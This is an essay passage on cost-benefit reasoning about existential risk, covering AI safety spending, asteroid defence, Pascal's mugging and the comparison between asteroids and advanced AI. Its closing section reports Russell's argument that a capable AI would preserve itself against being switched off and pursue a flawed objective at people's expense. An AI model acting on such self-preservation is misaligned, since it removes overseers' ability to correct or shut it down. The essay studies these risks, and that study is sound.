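The result of zero spending depends on how effective Jones assumes the first dollars are. On the baseline figures, the first billion dollars removes about 1/90,000 of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the first billion would have to remove about 1/3,400 of it to be worth the money to Americans. That is about 26 times as much as Jones assumes, but it could still be a modest target if good safety research is short of money, because the first billion would go to the most promising work.

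A rough calculation earlier in Jones's paper treats early spending very differently. It assumes that raising the budget by 1% always lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, however small the budget is. If *s* is the share of GDP spent on safety, then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = 0.01 × risk × 180

A 1% risk would justify spending about 1.8% of GDP, and a 0.1% risk about 0.18%, or 56 billion dollars a year. Counting ten years of costs reduces that to about 5.6 billion. On this assumption, the justified spending never falls to zero, because the first few dollars are extremely productive.

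So the same risk and the same value of life can justify either nothing or several billion dollars a year, depending on the returns to early spending. Nobody has measured those returns for AI safety, so other models have to assume them too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In one scenario, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. Gan describes the numerical results as a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk. If safety research worked that well, Jones's assumptions would be far too pessimistic.

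In a 2025 presentation of the model, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, about 100 billion dollars. That may be true for someone who puts the risk at several percent. If the risk is one in a thousand, removing all of it would be worth 3.4 trillion dollars, so justifying 100 billion would require evidence that a single year's spending would remove about 3% of the risk.

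### A package of specific measures

Shulman and Thornley avoid some of this difficulty by starting from a list of things to buy. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying that way over the next decade. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

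Their package would cost the US government less than 400 billion dollars over ten years. Most of the money would go toward countering biological threats, including through vaccine research, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. Up to 10 billion dollars would go to nuclear measures, and up to another 10 billion would go to AI safety and governance.

They expect the package to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation then runs as follows.

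1. A cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At 7 million dollars a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
3. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves 646 billion dollars.
4. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so their share is worth 517 billion dollars.

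The package therefore pays for itself even if people not yet born count for nothing. Several of the assumptions are deliberately cautious. If the package cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and each life is valued at $11.8 million with a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost. The calculation also leaves out benefits to everyone outside the United States. A measure too expensive for one country could be worth buying if several countries shared the cost.

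The weak point is the claim that the package would cut risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the available evidence, and judging that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may be if the total risk is 1.85%. But if the total risk were only one in a thousand per decade, a cut of 0.1 points would eliminate it entirely. If the package instead removed about a twentieth of it, the same proportion as in the 1.85% case, the benefit would be around 35 billion dollars, against a cost of up to 400 billion.

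Much of the package would still be justified despite this objection, because its biological measures also protect against ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States 16 trillion dollars. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to 32 billion dollars a year, more than the biological measures cost. This argument is based on a pandemic that has already happened and doesn't depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction.

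The case for the AI measures depends more on how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, 10 billion dollars of AI spending would break even if it removed about 1.5% of a one-in-a-thousand risk over the decade. It seems reasonable to hope that the first serious programme of research would achieve that reduction. The case for spending billions of dollars is therefore fairly strong even at one in a thousand, but the case for spending hundreds of billions is not.

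### What governments pay to prevent impacts

Governments have never spent anything close to 1% of GDP on defence against asteroids. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States spent less than 2 billion dollars on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024 and about 300 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about a thousandth of 1% of US GDP.

Chevalier calculates the value of a life implied by spending on asteroid defence. She takes the annual risk of an asteroid devastating the United States as 2.4 in a million and guesses that surveys and the DART test halved it. Over ten years, this lowers the chance of disaster by 12 in a million and saves about 4,000 American lives in expectation. She uses a generous cost of 3 billion dollars, or about 0.75 million dollars a life. Her benchmark, from Jones, is 7.5 million, so the government seems to be spending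 about a tenth of what its own rules would support.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Chevalier treats each of these impacts as killing all 340 million Americans. Slightly over 40% of the risk comes from asteroids that could destroy only a city. Leaving those out raises the implied value to about $1.2 million a life. The rest comes from larger asteroids that could make civilisation collapse, and if one of them killed a quarter of the population, the implied value would be about $5 million. Astronomers had also found most of the largest asteroids before 2015, so the later spending had less risk left to remove.

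A separate estimate still suggests that the money was well spent. In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) considers the roughly 600 million dollars spent on detection since the mid-1990s. Without that work, the chance of an impact by an asteroid 1 to 10 km wide was about 1 in 5,000 per century. Newberry assumes that such an impact would kill 1.9 billion people and that early detection would give a 1-in-20 chance of preventing those deaths. On these figures, detection cost 31,600 dollars per life saved, far less than any rich country values a life. The 1-in-20 figure is a placeholder, but it would have to be hundreds of times too high to reverse the conclusion.

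Newberry's figure counts lives worldwide. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so a government that cared only about them would pay about 760,000 dollars per American life. This difference supports one of Chevalier's explanations for low spending, which is that countries leave the work to each other because a nation that deflects an asteroid pays the full cost of protecting everyone. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, on a generous count, and other countries spend very little.

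Chevalier offers two further explanations. People may not think extinction is as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths, or they may find it hard to judge a risk with a very low probability. Lack of public support doesn't seem to be the problem, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggest in *The Paradox of Doom* that people also neglect catastrophic risks because the prospect of extinction makes them more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. That might matter for a risk of several percent per decade, but it can hardly explain asteroid budgets, because a chance of one in a million per century is too small to give anyone a reason to discount the future.

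The right amount to spend may depend partly on what the available work costs. AI Impacts, a research group, cites a 2010 report estimating that it would cost 250 million dollars a year for just under a decade to find 90% of asteroids over 140 m wide and test a deflection. The US budget for such work is now slightly above that before adjusting for inflation, though Congress set the survey goal in 2005 and at first provided little money for it. If the work costs 250 million dollars a year, placing a high value on life is a reason to do it promptly, but not to spend ten times that amount on it.

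*Evaluating Investments in Asteroid Detection Technologies to Prevent Catastrophic Impacts on Earth*, a recent study by Palley, Jose and colleagues in *Management Science*, compares the cost of specific telescopes with the lives they could save. It uses a decision tree with more than 200 branches, covering the size of the asteroid, where it lands and how much warning people get. According to a summary by the Darden School of Business, where one of the researchers works, the Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile is worth its estimated $700 million if a life is valued at more than $1.18 million. Adding NEO Surveyor, for another $800 million, is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than $3 million. A US road-safety agency recently used a value of about $14.2 million, well above both thresholds.

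Most of that benefit comes from preventing disasters that fall short of extinction. Palley and colleagues found that asteroids up to 140 m wide pose a greater combined threat than those over 500 m. As with pandemics, the benefit of preventing familiar kinds of disaster justifies much of the spending on protection against the worst case.

### Counting future people

Counting future people greatly increases the spending that a small risk of extinction would justify. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) estimated that the 20-billion-dollar asteroid defence Marks cites would cost about 2.50 dollars per year of life saved. If the system halves a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, that figure implies a future containing 16 quadrillion years of human life, the total for a population of ten billion over 1.6 million years.

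If we count only people now alive, with an average of 40 years left each, the same system would cost about 120,000 dollars per year of life saved. Newberry notes that government programmes commonly value a year of life at more than 100,000 dollars, so the defence would roughly break even. The project therefore looks extraordinary only when future people are counted. Shulman and Thornley object to presenting governments with figures such as Matheny's. They argue that the usual limits on cost per life-year are based on what present people will pay to protect themselves, and that most voters would reject the resulting spending if governments applied those limits to trillions of hypothetical descendants.

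It is natural to suppose that, once the future counts, a higher risk makes prevention more valuable. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that this can be wrong. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the chance of extinction is *r* in every century. The expected value of the future is

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

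If *r* is 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, but if *r* is 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it secures the present century, worth *v*, and the future beyond it, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

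*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Because *r* cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. Halving a high risk removes more danger, but when the risk is high, humanity will probably die out soon afterwards from something else.

Even so, a century of human life is very valuable. With a constant population of 8.2 billion, it contains 820 billion years of life, so removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing it saves an expected 820 million years. People now alive would gain about 330 million of those years, so counting future people multiplies the value by about 2.5.

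This assumes that the one-in-a-thousand risk is the only one. In Thorstad's model *r* is the total risk from all sources, and removing a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the total is high, so higher estimates of other risks weaken the case for reducing the risk from AI. If AI contributes 0.1 percentage points this century but the total is one in six, as Ord estimates, and stays there for ever, removing the AI risk is worth about 0.6% of a century, or 5 billion years of life. That is only about fifteen times the value to people now alive.

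Thorstad tries several changes to the model. In one, each century is better than the last, so that the hundredth is a hundred times as valuable as the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth half a century if the risk is 20% per century, and 50 centuries if it is 0.2%. This makes prevention more valuable, but a higher assumed risk now reduces its value even more sharply. Another change is to lower the risk in every future century as well, which helps less than one might expect. At 20%, a permanent cut of a tenth is worth only five-ninths of a century.

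The most promising reply is that the risk will not stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" between becoming powerful enough to destroy themselves and learning to control that power. If the risk falls to a lower level *r*₂ after this century, the future is worth *v*/*r*₂ to survivors, so the gain becomes *f* × *v* × *r*/*r*₂. With a risk of 0.1% now and 0.01% afterwards, prevention is ten times as valuable as in the simple model. With 20% now and the same risk afterwards, it is 2,000 times as valuable.

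The benefit of reducing this century's risk shrinks if the dangerous period lasts longer, because humanity still has to survive the rest of it. Thorstad assumes a risk of 20% per century during that period and calculates the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
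|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far or so soon. If new technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future more dangerous still. Moving to other planets would protect people against asteroids, but natural hazards are a tiny part of the risk that pessimists worry about. Thorstad thinks the best argument for a safer future is an economic one by Leopold Aschenbrenner. It holds that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should devote more of their resources to safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists blame technology. The model also assumes that society spends the right amount on safety. The asteroid budgets give some reason to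 doubt that assumption, since countries seem to rely on each other to pay for shared protection.

Gan reports a 2026 finding by Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner that faster technological development can lower the total risk over time if stagnation is also dangerous, because people spend less time exposed to the danger. That would make a short dangerous period more plausible, though it does not show that the risk afterwards would be as low as one in 10,000 per century. Advanced AI might also end the dangerous period by helping a single authority manage the other risks, a possibility that Thorstad sets aside but that could change the answer.

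Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't set their budgets this way even if the time of perils is real. A state that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly important might cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or keep people in sealed colonies ready to rebuild civilisation. Voters would not tolerate such policies for long. Shulman and Thornley propose that governments spend what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, then add as much protection of the distant future, such as refuges, as citizens are willing to fund.

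## Is the argument a form of Pascal's mugging?

Critics call reasoning Pascal's mugging when it could lead a government to cut pensions for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. The name comes from a thought experiment in which a stranger with an unbelievable story talks someone out of their money. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because the reward for believers, if God exists, is infinite. The thought experiment produces a similar result with finite numbers.

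### The mugger's offer

In the original story, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The next step up, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

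The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the victim can't make the probability low enough to offset the size of the threat. Yudkowsky was using a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes half as probable with each extra bit of information needed to describe it. Describing a stranger with magic powers takes many bits, but the number of people he threatens adds very few, since "3^^^^3" is only six characters long. The stranger can therefore raise the stakes enormously without making his story much less probable. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow this rule strictly would let one far-fetched threat override everything else. He wouldn't pay the five dollars, but he couldn't say what principle justified refusing.

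One objection is that the stranger might just as easily kill the people because he was paid. But the chance that paying causes the deaths would have to exactly cancel the chance that it prevents them, because with stakes this large, any remaining difference would determine the decision.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, puts numbers on the victim's reasoning. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return he promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger can and will do this. The expected gain is

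10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days

and Pascal hands over the wallet. Earlier in the conversation he had resisted an ordinary bribe by becoming more sceptical as the promised sum rose, which is how sensible people treat swindlers. To escape the final offer the same way, his credence would have to fall at least as fast as the promise grows, however large it gets.

### From expected value to fanaticism

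Pascal loses his wallet because he maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value. If a certain good is worth *u*, a prize worth more than *u*/*p*, offered with probability *p*, has a higher expected value, however small *p* is, as long as it is above zero. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that a tiny probability of a large enough good can outweigh any certain good. A fanatic would give up saving a billion lives for certain to get a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving 10²⁵, even though the gamble would almost certainly save nobody.

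In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that fanaticism is harder to reject than it seems. They imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of 10 years, then one that gives about a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

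At the 693rd trade, the person holds a ticket that gives a 50.04% chance of 10⁶⁹² years of life, and the devil offers a 49.99% chance of 10⁶⁹³ years. Refusing means giving up ten times as much life to avoid an extra one-in-2,000 chance of dying that night. Like all the trades, this one multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, and turning it down seems absurdly timid. But someone who accepts 50,000 trades has only about a one in 5 × 10²¹ chance of surviving the night.

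Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory must be one of three kinds. A "timid" theory at some point rules out accepting a slightly lower probability of a good outcome, however much better that outcome would be. A "reckless" theory is roughly what other philosophers call fanatical. The third kind allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas say little about this last kind, and most of the debate is about the other two.

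### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The most direct way to stop the mugger is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. Kosonen describes several proposed thresholds in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022). The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000. He took this to be the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a danger that reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. The philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that won't happen, but he thinks other people may reasonably choose differently. Nicholas Smith argues that people may ignore very small probabilities but don't have to.

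Pascal would have refused to hand over his wallet if he had applied any of the three numerical thresholds. But the thresholds differ by a factor of up to 200 billion, which suggests that nobody has found a principled way to set one.

In Buffon's own example, a one-in-10,000 chance of dying each day adds up to about 3.6% a year, so a man who dismissed the danger every morning would never see a reason to make a will. Alexander Pruss (2022) suggests applying the cut-off to policies instead of single decisions, so that someone who expects to face the same small chance many times considers the combined risk. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that a threshold also makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one when both fall below it. Someone using Buffon's threshold would pay nothing to cut a one-in-20,000 risk of death to one in a million.

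Another difficulty is that any event can be described in enough detail to make it improbable. If there is a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century, the chance that it happens in a particular hour is about one in five million. Someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each hour separately would mistakenly ignore the whole risk.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, "tail discounting". It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends, so splitting an outcome into finer pieces makes no difference. Kosonen points out that this version wouldn't require anyone to ignore extinction, even if extinction were very improbable, as long as worse futures and better futures each had a reasonable chance.

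Tail discounting still gives strange results near the threshold. Creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one happy life with a probability just above it. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen adds that a series of choices can lead a tail discounter to pay for something they could have kept for free.

Another argument for ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't depend on how much they matter. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is rarely fine-grained enough to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability, so rounding down to zero is sometimes reasonable. This seems the most natural response to the mugger, since Pascal has no evidence that could distinguish a probability of one in 10 quadrillion from one in 10 quintillion.

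### Putting a limit on value

Another response keeps the small probabilities and limits how good an outcome can be. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving *N* lives is

*N* / (*N* + 10 billion)

This is nearly proportional to *N* when *N* is small, but it never reaches 1. However many lives the mugger promises to save, at odds of one in 10 quadrillion his offer is worth no more than a millionth of a life saved for certain. There is also reason to accept a limit apart from the mugging case, since Kosonen notes that the standard axioms used to derive expected utility theory already require one.

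The limit causes trouble even when no probability is small. Beckstead and Thomas suppose that 10 billion years of happy life is very close to the maximum value, then compare two coin tosses. The first gives 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who accepts the limit has to prefer the first toss, because the extra second of misery counts for more than all the extra happy years.

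A limit on the total value of the world also makes local decisions depend on distant events. If many wonderful lives in remote galaxies had already brought the total close to the maximum, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value.

### Accepting fanaticism

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism in *In Defence of Fanaticism*. According to a summary of the paper, anyone who rejects fanaticism must say that somewhere in a sequence like the devil's, a trivial good at one probability is better than an astronomical good at a slightly lower probability. Wilkinson also makes an "Egyptology" argument, similar to the one about remote galaxies, that a person who rejects fanaticism might have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before deciding how to help people today.

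The Egyptology argument depends on the principle that things we can't affect should make no difference to our choices. That principle is less secure than it looks. Kosonen cites a proof by Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, that in its general form it conflicts with another very plausible one, roughly that a gamble can't be worse if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. (The proof assumes that a loss nearby can always be made up by a large enough gain far away.)

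Accepting fanaticism means paying the mugger, and Beckstead and Thomas show that it can also lead to something worse, Pascal's original wager. If a minute chance of some finite reward is better than any certain good, the same chance of an infinite reward must be better too. Fanatics who admit any possibility of an infinite reward will therefore give up every finite good for a chance at it.

The St Petersburg gamble is also a problem for people who maximize expected value. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Someone who maximizes expected value should therefore want to give back whatever they win and play again.

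Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism. Kosonen likewise thinks that resolving the paradoxes requires giving up some compelling principle of rationality. Basing public policy on a guess about which principle to give up would be rash, so it matters whether the argument about existential risk depends on probabilities this small.

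### Is one in a thousand small enough?

One in a thousand is ten times Buffon's threshold, which is the highest of the three, and about two trillion times Monton's. People also take precautions against much rarer events. An American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash is about one in 9,000, and some people buy insurance against it. For someone who makes 1,000 car journeys a year, that is about one in nine million per journey, and wearing a seatbelt is still sensible.

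Extinction by asteroid is much less likely. Kosonen puts the remaining risk from asteroids over 10 km wide at 1 in 15 billion this century, far below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Anyone who uses either threshold to dismiss small risks has to dismiss this one too.

However, no single action removes the whole risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI kills everyone this century, and a programme removes 1% of that risk. The programme lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.099%, a change of one in 100,000, and saves about 82,000 lives in expectation. If a thousand people contribute equally, each lowers the probability by about one in 100 million and saves about 82 lives in expectation.

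Kosonen uses the same figures, from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, and assumes that the programme costs a billion dollars. A donor who gives 10,000 dollars then lowers the probability by one in 10 billion. For asteroid detection, the corresponding figure is one in 33,000 trillion.

| What the probability refers to | Probability | Buffon (1 in 10,000) | Condorcet (1 in 144,768) | Monton (1 in 2 quadrillion) |
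|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole risk from AI | 1 in 1,000 | counts | counts | counts |
| Effect of a billion-dollar programme | 1 in 100,000 | ignored | counts | counts |
| Effect of one of a thousand contributors | 1 in 100 million | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Effect of 10,000 dollars for AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | ignored | ignored | counts |
| Effect of 10,000 dollars for asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | ignored | ignored | ignored |

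A critic can therefore accept that the risk is serious and still say that a donor who tries to reduce it is being mugged. Kosonen considers this the strongest threshold-based objection to long-term causes.

### The risk, the programme or the person?

Kosonen replies to the critic with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth unless it is stopped. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%. But if every operator applies Buffon's threshold to their own system, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

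Voting raises the same problem. Suppose a voter has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million people 100 dollars better off. The expected benefit of the vote is 3,000 dollars, which is a good reason to spend an hour at the polling station. A voter who ignores chances that small can't count this benefit as a reason to vote. Kosonen mentions another possible reason, the philosopher Julia Nefsky's idea that a vote can help bring about a result without deciding it.

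Safety engineers would do great harm if they each ignored risks below some threshold. Suppose an airliner has 1,000 critical parts, and the engineer responsible for each one ignores any chance of fatal failure below one in 100 million per flight. If every part is just under that limit, the chance of a fatal failure is about one in 100,000 per flight. With around 100,000 airline flights a day, there would be about one crash a day. Engineers avoid this by setting a safety target for the whole aircraft and working out how reliable each part must be to meet it.

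These cases suggest that if there is a threshold, people should apply it to what they can achieve together. Kosonen admits that it is unclear whose choices to include, and that what one person ought to do would depend on whether distant strangers faced the same choice. A commenter on a summary of Kosonen's 2023 working paper asks why someone who cares only about consequences should consider the collective probability, since nobody gets to choose what everyone else does. That is a fair question for someone committed to ignoring small chances. But a person who simply multiplies the 82,000 lives by their share of the work gets 82 lives, and can see that this is worth a lot without a theory of collective action.

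The question is simpler for a government, because it chooses the whole programme, but Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 still looks too high. A government that used this threshold would reject each of a thousand programmes that lowered the chance of a national disaster by one in 100,000, even though together they could lower that chance by a percentage point.

Considering many people's choices together doesn't strengthen the case for paying the mugger. If a million people pay him, the chance that any of them gets the reward is still one in 10 quadrillion, because either he has magic powers or he doesn't. Contributions to safety research can also fail together, for example if AI was never going to be dangerous or if the research is useless. But if the risk is one in a thousand and the research could work, more contributions can reduce the risk further.

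### When the future decides everything

The charge is strongest against people who count future generations without limit. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a stranger in a pub who tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes the pub's ale is developing vaccines but needs another two pounds to pay its electricity bill, so the descendant can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint.

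Kosonen quotes Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives. If the pint has a one in 10²⁰ chance of saving humanity, it saves 10,000 lives in expectation. The stranger adds that Pascal will have to spend every waking moment working out which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity.

If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, reducing even a one-in-a-trillion risk from AI by 1% would save ten billion lives in expectation. If someone would reach the same conclusion whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in a trillion, their conclusion doesn't depend on evidence about AI, and sceptics are right to distrust the argument.

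Kosonen replies that the argument doesn't need nearly so large a future. She leaves out digital minds and space settlements, which account for the largest estimates, and assumes that humanity survives on Earth for 87,000 years. That gives about 12 trillion future lives, so the $10,000 donation to AI safety saves about 1,200 of them in expectation.

The chance of reaching even this future depends on the level of risk. If the total risk is one in a thousand per century, humanity has a 42% chance of lasting 87,000 years. If it is one in six per century and stays there, the chance is about one in 10⁶⁹. People who think the present is very dangerous therefore also need the danger to be temporary, a "time of perils" in Sagan's phrase. Otherwise, the long future they hope for is much less likely than the mugger's payoff.

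A case based only on people now alive avoids most of this, because the stakes can't exceed 8.2 billion lives. If the mugger threatens to kill everyone, and the chance that he can and will is one in 10 quadrillion, preventing that is still worth about 8 dollars at 10 million dollars a life. But he can't get more by naming a bigger number. The AI programme costs a billion dollars, and the American lives it saves in expectation are worth 34 billion. A limit on value doesn't necessarily defeat the case for the programme either. With the illustrative formula above, the programme is as good as saving about 45,000 lives for certain, compared with 82,000 without a limit.

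The present-lives case is weaker for a private donor. Kosonen's figures put the cost of AI safety at about $12,000 for each present life saved. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2020 that insecticide-treated bednets save a life for a little over $4,000. If the programme still removes 1% of the risk, a donor who counts only people now alive should prefer the bednets unless the risk from AI is at least about 0.3%.

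## How far does the comparison between asteroids and advanced AI hold?

People who compare advanced AI to an asteroid may be arguing that waiting is foolish, that ignoring experts is foolish, or that governments already plan for unlikely disasters. Each argument depends on a different similarity between AI and asteroids, so a difference that defeats one argument may not weaken the others.

### What each version assumes

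In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) uses an asteroid to argue against delaying work on AI risk. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long the work would take.

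Russell assumes that astronomers have already detected an asteroid on course to hit Earth. That is a fair reply to Ng, who said that the danger from AI was too distant to matter, but it gives no reason to believe that the danger is real. When a collision is merely possible, it can be right to wait, as it was with the asteroid 2024 YR4.

The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, complains that people are ignoring experts. The title refers to a 2021 film in which lobbyists, politicians and celebrity gossip defeat scientists' workable plan to deflect an object heading for Earth. Tegmark imagines that half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He cites a 2022 survey in which, he says, half of AI researchers gave AI at least that chance.

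This version of the comparison only works if a 10% estimate from AI researchers deserves as much trust as one from astronomers. It also isn't about a small probability, since 10% is ten times the level at which SMPAG would start planning a mission. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a thousand can't use Tegmark's asteroid comparison to argue for emergency action.

Only the contingency-planning version of the comparison concerns low probabilities. It assumes that the chance of an AI catastrophe can be compared with the background rate of asteroid impacts, and that something useful can be done in advance. It doesn't require an asteroid to have been found on course for Earth, or most experts to be worried.

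### What astronomers know

Astronomers understand how an asteroid would cause damage. Gravity determines its path, and its mass and speed determine the energy of the impact. Nobody can describe an AI catastrophe that precisely, but Russell outlines how one could happen. In his account, engineers build AI systems to pursue a fixed objective, and nobody can write down an objective that covers everything people care about. A system far more capable than people would then pursue the flawed objective at their expense. Tegmark compares this to the extinction of the West African black rhino, which people wiped out without hating it.

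Other experts reject the outline. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replies that a machine would have reason to preserve itself even without such an instinct, because it could hardly achieve its objective after someone switched it off.

The best reply to the complaint about mechanism is that extinction by asteroid is partly a guess too. Astronomers can calculate a collision, but not whether a 10 km asteroid would kill everyone, and Kent allows a factor of ten for this uncertainty. The disagreement about AI is much larger. Understanding a mechanism well can also show that there is no danger. In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and an analysis based on established physics gave convincing reasons why it would not. AI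 researchers have no comparable theory with which to rule out a catastrophe.

Astronomers can usually determine by observation whether an asteroid will hit Earth. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) includes a simple model in which a system with probability *r* of causing a catastrophe fails each test with probability *r*. In the model, very dangerous systems fail repeatedly, but the tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

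Such tests would be almost useless for small risks. A system with a one-in-a-hundred risk would pass ten in a row 90% of the time, and one with a one-in-a-thousand risk would pass 99% of the time, so ten passes would be only weak evidence for the lower risk. Bostrom deliberately assumes weak tests, and researchers may invent better ones, but nobody can assume that evidence about AI will converge as orbital data do.

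Asteroids and advanced AI also differ in the defences available. Since the DART test in 2022, engineers have known that they can move a small asteroid, whereas Tegmark, who works on AI safety, writes of his own field that "we've failed to develop a trustworthy plan". Russell's asteroid example suggests a reply to this objection, because his emergency project would also have to develop a way to stop the asteroid. Before DART, governments had no proven way to move a real asteroid either, and they were right to pay for the research.

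### A hazard that people build

An asteroid on course for Earth will hit unless somebody acts, whereas advanced AI will exist only if somebody builds it. AI catastrophes therefore have no natural rate, and anyone who estimates their probability is partly forecasting what companies and governments will decide to do. Not building advanced AI is also a defence that needs no new technology.

However, for any single company or country, the AI that others are building is a lot like an asteroid because, as Tegmark puts it, "No player can pause alone." He still thinks humanity as a whole has a choice, and he mocks the fear of losing a race to China as "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first". I think the comparison holds when one laboratory is deciding what to do, but not when all of them could agree on a treaty.

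In a closer comparison by Russell, people plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. They create the danger themselves, and they can remove it by planning properly or by staying at home.

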